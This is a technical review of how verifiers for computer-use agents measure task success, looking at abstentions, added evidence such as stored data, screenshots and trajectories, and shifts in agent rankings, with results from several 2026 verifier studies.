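The true rate is 60%, and only the range includes it. But the range can be wide. In Sun and colleagues' tests with machine access, VeriCUA abstained on 18% of AndroidWorld runs, 22% of OSWorld runs and 30% of ScienceBoard runs. Abstaining on 30% of runs gives a range 30 points wide, which cannot separate two similar agents.

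Reviewing a random sample of the unresolved runs can narrow the range of possible success rates. Suppose the verifier confirms 90 successes in 200 runs and abstains on 40. If people review 20 of those 40 and find 15 successes, the estimated success rate is (90 + 0.75 × 40)/200, or 60%. The reviewers need evidence that the verifier lacked, such as access to the portal, or they may only be guessing.

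How a comparison counts abstentions can also make one combination rule look better than another. Sun and colleagues combined three passes of VeriCUA over the same Android runs by keeping any verdict that a pass reached and abstaining if two verdicts conflicted. This wrongly failed only 2 runs, while a majority vote that treated abstentions as failures wrongly failed about 20. But the combined passes abstained on 22% of the runs. When those abstentions also counted as failures, both methods agreed with the benchmark's labels on about 80% of runs. The main gain was that VeriCUA flagged doubtful runs, which helps if someone can examine them later.

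A verifier's false positive count means little without the number of successes it confirms, because a verifier that abstains on every run never passes a failure. Abrich tested the tool on 52 runs of hospital administration tasks. Without it, 32 runs ended in a silent error and 20 in a correct completion. With it, one run ended in a silent error, six were confirmed as complete, and the tool referred the other 45 to a person. The agent had completed the task correctly in 17 of those 45.

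## How much does the measured success rate change when a signal is added?

To isolate the effect of a signal, a tester has to score the same runs with and without it and change nothing else. Few studies do this, and most of them report how often the verifier agreed with reference verdicts, not the success rate it would have produced. In a few cases, the published figures are detailed enough to calculate that rate.

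### Files and databases added to GUI checks

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA, their verifier that checks each requirement separately, on 74 AndroidWorld runs, with access to either the interface alone or the interface plus files and databases. The reference verdicts came from the benchmark's official evaluator, which had passed 33 runs and failed 41.

Adding stored data raised VeriCUA's recall (the share of successful runs it passed) from 57.6% to 87.9% and its accuracy from 77.0% to 90.5%. It wrongly passed 3 of the 41 failed runs both with and without stored data. Every additional correct decision depended on a file or a record in an application's data store.

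The table below converts these results into success rates. Apart from the false positives, its figures are calculations from the published percentages.

| Evidence | Successes passed | Failures passed | Undecided runs | Success rate, undecided counted as failures | Success rate, undecided excluded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GUI only | 19 of 33 | 3 of 41 | 41 | 29.7% (22/74) | 66.7% (22/33) |
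| GUI, files and databases | 29 of 33 | 3 of 41 | 13 | 43.2% (32/74) | 52.5% (32/61) |

The paper counts abstentions as failures. On that basis, adding stored data as a signal raised the measured success rate by 13.5 percentage points, bringing it close to the official rate of 44.6%.

Much of the gap between the two conditions comes from undecided runs. With the GUI alone, VeriCUA missed 14 successes. It wrongly marked one as a failure and abstained on the other 13 because the interface didn't provide enough evidence for a verdict.

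Whether the measured success rate rises or falls depends on how undecided runs are counted. If a tester excludes them, adding stored data lowers the rate from 66.7% to 52.5%. With the GUI alone, VeriCUA abstained on 28 of the 41 failures but only 13 of the 33 successes, so successes were overrepresented among the runs it decided. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the rate both with all undecided runs counted as failures and with all counted as successes. This gives a range of 29.7% to 85.1% with the GUI alone and 43.2% to 60.8% with stored data, so the extra signal makes the range about a third as wide.

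The gain may be smaller on other benchmarks. AndroidWorld's official evaluator also inspects stored data, and VeriCUA could read every store available to the evaluator, so some of the added agreement may come from reading the same records. The sample is also small. Three false positives among 41 failures are consistent with a true false-positive rate from about 3% to 19%, so the test could easily have missed a modest change.

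### Screenshots added to checks on stored data

Sun and colleagues also added the signals in the opposite order. They combined the verdicts of three VeriCUA passes that used code and structured data, then added a pass that could inspect screenshots and image files. Agreement with the official evaluator rose from 80.9% to 87.0%.

Some of this gain came from the extra pass. When Sun and colleagues included the visual pass but kept the total number of passes the same, agreement was 84.3%. A little over half of the gain therefore remained when the verifier got a different kind of evidence without an extra pass.

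The percentages are consistent with 115 runs, with correct verdicts rising from 93 to 100. Judging by the error counts, the visual pass identified seven successes that had been undecided, without increasing false positives. By this calculation, the measured success rate rose by 6.1 points.

An ordinary benchmark would probably show a smaller change, because this set was chosen to include difficult cases. Sun and colleagues kept a run if the agent had claimed a success that the official evaluator rejected, if different setups of the verifier disagreed, or if any pass abstained. That removed many easy runs where another signal could not have changed the verdict. If the 115 runs had come from a set of 230 and the visual pass had changed nothing in the other half, the gain across all 230 would have been only 3 points.

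### Why the score can go up or down

A new signal raises the measured success rate when it confirms successes the verifier would otherwise have rejected or left undecided, and lowers it when it reveals failures the verifier would otherwise have passed. For the expense claim, a database query could do either.

Both directions appear in Sun and colleagues' results on three benchmarks. These success rates are again calculations from published precision, recall and accuracy:

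| Verifier | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Official evaluator | 44.6% | 44.3% | 23.7% |
| Model judging the final screenshot | 39.2% | 48.8% | 33.1% |
| Script written by a model for each task | 48.6% | 49.0% | 33.7% |
| VeriCUA with machine access | 43.2% | 39.3% | 18.3% |

Replacing the screenshot judge with VeriCUA raises the measured success rate on AndroidWorld and lowers it on the other two benchmarks. On ScienceBoard, the rate fell entirely because VeriCUA rejected more failed runs. Both verifiers passed 24 of the 40 successful runs, but the screenshot judge also passed 32 failed runs, while VeriCUA passed seven.

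This compares whole verifiers, so the extra signals explain only part of the difference. VeriCUA also writes requirements, makes many more model calls and can abstain. The AndroidWorld column is less certain than the others because the paper's false positive rates for that benchmark are slightly inconsistent with its other figures.

Adding a signal can also raise the measured success rate while making each pass less reliable. Lù and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-4o mini either the final screenshot alone or the screenshot and the accessibility tree, then compared its verdicts with experts' verdicts. Adding the tree raised recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passed, from 78.3% to 81.7%, but lowered precision, the share of passed runs that were successful, from 64.5% to 62.1%.

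For every 100 runs that the experts called successful, the judge passed about 121 with the screenshot alone and 132 with both the screenshot and the tree. Roughly 3 of the additional passes were correct and 7 were wrong. Adding the tree raised a success rate that was already too high. Lù and colleagues suggest that the additional information distracted the judge. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is an old, small model, and a current one may handle both inputs better.

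The score can also rise because the agent uses the signal during the run. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records progress only after a verifier has checked the evidence for it. With MiniMax-M3, this system raised the success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 75.2% to 78.9%. The benchmark's scoring was the same in both cases, so the rise came from a change in the agent's work. The system also added planning and memory, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from verification.

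### When the reference is wrong

The official evaluators in these comparisons make mistakes too. On OSWorld, VeriCUA passed 28 runs that the official scripts had failed. Sun and colleagues conclude that about 18 of these were successes, which would leave VeriCUA with about ten false positives.

Correcting those 18 verdicts would raise the official success rate from 44.3% to about 49.3%, assuming the scripts' other verdicts were right. VeriCUA's rate would stay at 39.3%. Its pass verdicts would be more reliable than the published comparison suggests, but it would still miss many successes.

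The correction would probably help the other verifiers too. The screenshot judge had 56 apparent false positives on OSWorld, and some of them may be the same wrongly rejected runs. Correcting only the disagreements with VeriCUA would therefore give VeriCUA an unfair advantage.

Sun and colleagues also used VeriCUA to check 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the benchmark's on 81 of them. A model from another developer judged those 81 runs without seeing either verdict. Its verdicts matched VeriCUA's on 51 runs and the benchmark's on 20, and were uncertain on the other ten.

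This is good evidence that many of the disagreements were errors in the benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about any single run, because the second model was given only the instruction, the agent's log and up to ten screenshots. Another model following the same procedure agreed with VeriCUA on 34 of the 51 runs it decided.

### The trajectory added to the final state

A verifier may need the trajectory as well as the final state, for example when a task requires the agent to consult a certain account before writing a report. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* with a verifier called Sauron. Their agents were personal assistants that used software tools, not a GUI, so the effect sizes may differ for computer-use agents.

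Sauron judges each requirement separately and marks it as met or unmet. The study scored these verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, precision is the share of requirements the verifier marked unmet that really were unmet. Recall is the share of unmet requirements that the verifier found. F1 is 1 if the verifier finds every unmet requirement and raises no false alarms.

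On 860 requirements, Sauron's F1 was 0.96 with both the final state and the trajectory, and 0.81 without the trajectory. If precision and recall were equal, Sauron would miss 19 of every 100 unmet requirements without the trajectory instead of four, with a matching rise in false alarms.

The test set probably exaggerates the trajectory's usual value because part of it came from runs with deliberately planted faults, many of which left evidence only in the trajectory. On 2,586 requirements from 100 runs without planted faults, the rival verifier Gandalf scored 0.92 without the trajectory, and Sauron scored 0.96. The difference was larger for requirements about how the agent worked (0.90 against 0.97) than for those about the result (0.93 against 0.96). Gandalf also differs from Sauron in other ways, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the trajectory alone.

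Sanayei and colleagues also gave the full trajectory to verifiers that normally work without it. They used 637 pairs, each a run with a planted fault and its clean counterpart. They scored each verifier by the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of clean runs it flagged. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that flags both kinds of run at the same rate scores 0.

| Verifier | Normal evidence | Score | Score with the full trajectory added |
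|---|---|---:|---:|
| Autorubric | Agent's final response | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| Gandalf | Final response and stored state | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Sauron | Final response, stored state and trajectory | 0.95 | Not applicable |

Adding the full trajectory helped Gandalf and Autorubric a great deal overall, but both still failed on silent write failures. In these, the agent tries to change something but the stored state stays the same, as with the falsely confirmed expense claim. Gandalf scored −0.10 on these faults and Autorubric −0.20, which means both flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Sauron scored 1.00 by comparing the agent's recorded actions with the stored state.

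Autorubric's result is unsurprising, because a write can appear successful in the trajectory even when nothing was stored. Gandalf's result is more informative, because Gandalf had the trajectory and could inspect the state, yet did not reliably detect that the two conflicted. Giving a verifier another signal therefore doesn't guarantee that it will compare that signal with the others.

A verifier called Archipelago also scored 1.00 on silent write failures by comparing snapshots from before and after the run, without the trajectory. It scored only 0.08 overall because it did poorly on most other kinds of fault. Comparing snapshots was therefore enough to detect a missing write, and the trajectory was more useful for other faults.

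These tests come from Sauron's designers, used runs by a single model, and included only 49 pairs for each kind of fault. In the runs without planted faults, Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 requirements. Another signal would have settled very few of these disagreements, because all but three were about how to read the requirement.

### Judges with access to the environment

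*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that judged a run from its record alone with the same models when they could also use tools to investigate. The 516 runs covered web searches, work with files and databases, and tasks in office programs. For everything except the searches, the team replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state so that the judge could inspect it.

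Access raised the average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 104 runs in office programs are the closest to ordinary computer use:

| Program | GPT-5 mini without access | With access | DeepSeek V3.2 without access | With access |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
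| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |

These labels are more reliable than raw benchmark verdicts because people checked all the office runs. However, the F1 scores do not show how the success rate would change. The same improvement could come from passing more successful runs, which raises the rate, or from rejecting more failed ones, which lowers it.

A judge with tools can also take many steps, and in some tests its F1 rose when Shi and colleagues allowed it more steps. Part of the gain from access may therefore come from a longer investigation, and not only from the added evidence.

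More signals did not always help on the office tasks. Shi and colleagues let the judge read the accessibility tree, screenshots or both. Using both worked best for Excel, screenshots alone worked best for Word, and the tree alone did about as well as both for PowerPoint. The Word result could easily be chance, since it comes from only 24 runs.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a screenshot-based judge with programs that read application state directly, using the same checklists on 120 desktop runs and human verdicts as the reference. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 runs (94%) and the judge on 95 (79%). Some of the agent mistakes that decided the verdict were tiny on screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.

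Much of the programs' final advantage over the screenshot judge came from better checks, not only from the added signal. The programs could already read the applications' state before Wei and colleagues repaired them, but they agreed with people on only about 85% of the runs. The repairs raised their advantage from about 6 points to 15.

The comparison also favours state checks because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks that needed visual judgement, such as deciding whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. A screenshot would be most likely to help on those tasks.

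### Can a stronger model replace a signal?

A stronger model can sometimes make up for missing access to the environment, depending on which models a tester compares. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro without access scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5 mini with access (72.4) but lower than DeepSeek V3.2 with access (77.3).

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on OSReward. On its hardest runs, a single judge that used Gemini 3 Flash once per run was right 57.0% of the time, while VeriCUA, using the same model, was right 70.4%. Switching the single judge to Claude Opus 4.8 raised its accuracy to 69.7%. On the full collection, the single judge with Opus was slightly more accurate than VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash (89.7% against 87.2%).

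In that comparison, both verifiers had only the recording, so a stronger model could close the gap by reading it better. On AndroidWorld, where VeriCUA could also read stored data, moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the screenshot judge's accuracy by only 1.3 points, to 79.7%, and VeriCUA's by 1.4 points, to 91.9%, so the gap stayed at about 12 points.

This fits the earlier argument that a better model cannot recover a fact that is missing from its evidence, but the AndroidWorld test covered only 74 runs and two models from the same developer.

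### When a second verifier changes almost nothing

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents use websites redesigned in the styles of different periods. Scripts score nearly all of its tasks. To test the scripts, Ishmam and Marino also had GPT-5.1 judge a set of runs, and the two methods agreed on 99.87% of them.

That figure corresponds to a single disagreement, since one changed verdict in 768 runs would move the success rate by 0.13 points. A tester who looked only at this result might conclude that a second verifier is unnecessary.

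But the runs came from a strong agent that followed plans refined by people, and GPT-5.1 judged 98.57% of them successful. A verifier that passed every run would have agreed with GPT-5.1 almost as often. The sample contained at most 11 failures, so the test provides little evidence of how well either method catches mistakes.

Both verifiers compared the agent's final answer with a reference answer, so the second added no state signal. Comparing answers is reasonable for the many tasks that ask a question.

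It is less safe for purchases. The shop shows a confirmation code after an order, and the agent includes the code in its answer. The code depends only on the product and the chosen option, so an agent that accidentally placed the same order twice would report the expected code, and both verifiers could pass the run. A query that counted the orders would reveal the duplicate.

### When the ranking of agents changes

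If a signal raises or lowers every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. For two agents, A and B:

A's new lead = A's old lead + (change in A's score − change in B's score)

The order reverses when the new signal favours B by more than A's old lead. This can happen if the agents fail in different ways. Suppose each agent attempts 200 expense claims, and a screen-based verifier passes every run that ends on a thank-you page. All successful runs end there, as do some failures:

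| Agent | Claims stored correctly | False thank-you pages | Score from the screen | Score with a database query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 110 | 30 | 70% | 55% |
| B | 124 | 4 | 64% | 62% |

The query lowers A's score by 15 points and B's by 2, so A goes from 6 points ahead of B to 7 points behind.

The reversal between GPT-4o and Qwen in Lù and colleagues' WebArena results was not the only one. The table below adds two benchmarks and a GPT-4o judge that read the accessibility tree. It leaves out Llama 3.3, which never beat the other three agents.

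| Benchmark | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Benchmark's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Claude, GPT-4o, Qwen | Claude, Qwen, GPT-4o | Claude, Qwen, GPT-4o |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen | GPT-4o, then Claude and Qwen tied | Claude, then GPT-4o and Qwen tied |
| WorkArena++ | Claude and GPT-4o tied, then Qwen | Claude, Qwen, GPT-4o | Qwen, Claude, GPT-4o |

On VisualWebArena, the experts scored GPT-4o above Claude, 35.9% to 28.3%, while the benchmark's checks scored Claude above GPT-4o, 23.9% to 17.4%. On WorkArena++, the checks ranked Qwen first, but the experts ranked it below both Claude and GPT-4o. The three methods differ in how they interpret evidence as well as in what they read, so the changes in rank cannot be attributed to the signals alone. Each agent also had at most 100 runs per benchmark, so small leads are unreliable.

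Sun and colleagues' WebArena results hint that adding one signal can affect agents unequally. When OS-Themis, one of the simpler judges, received screenshots as well as accessibility trees, its accuracy fell by 4.2 points on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rose by 0.4 points on runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are changes in accuracy, and the paper does not give the success rates the judge would have assigned to each agent.

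None of these studies measures how the ranking of agents changes when a tester adds one state signal to an otherwise unchanged verifier. Measuring this would require scoring several agents on the same tasks with and without the signal, and publishing each agent's passes, failures and abstentions under both conditions.
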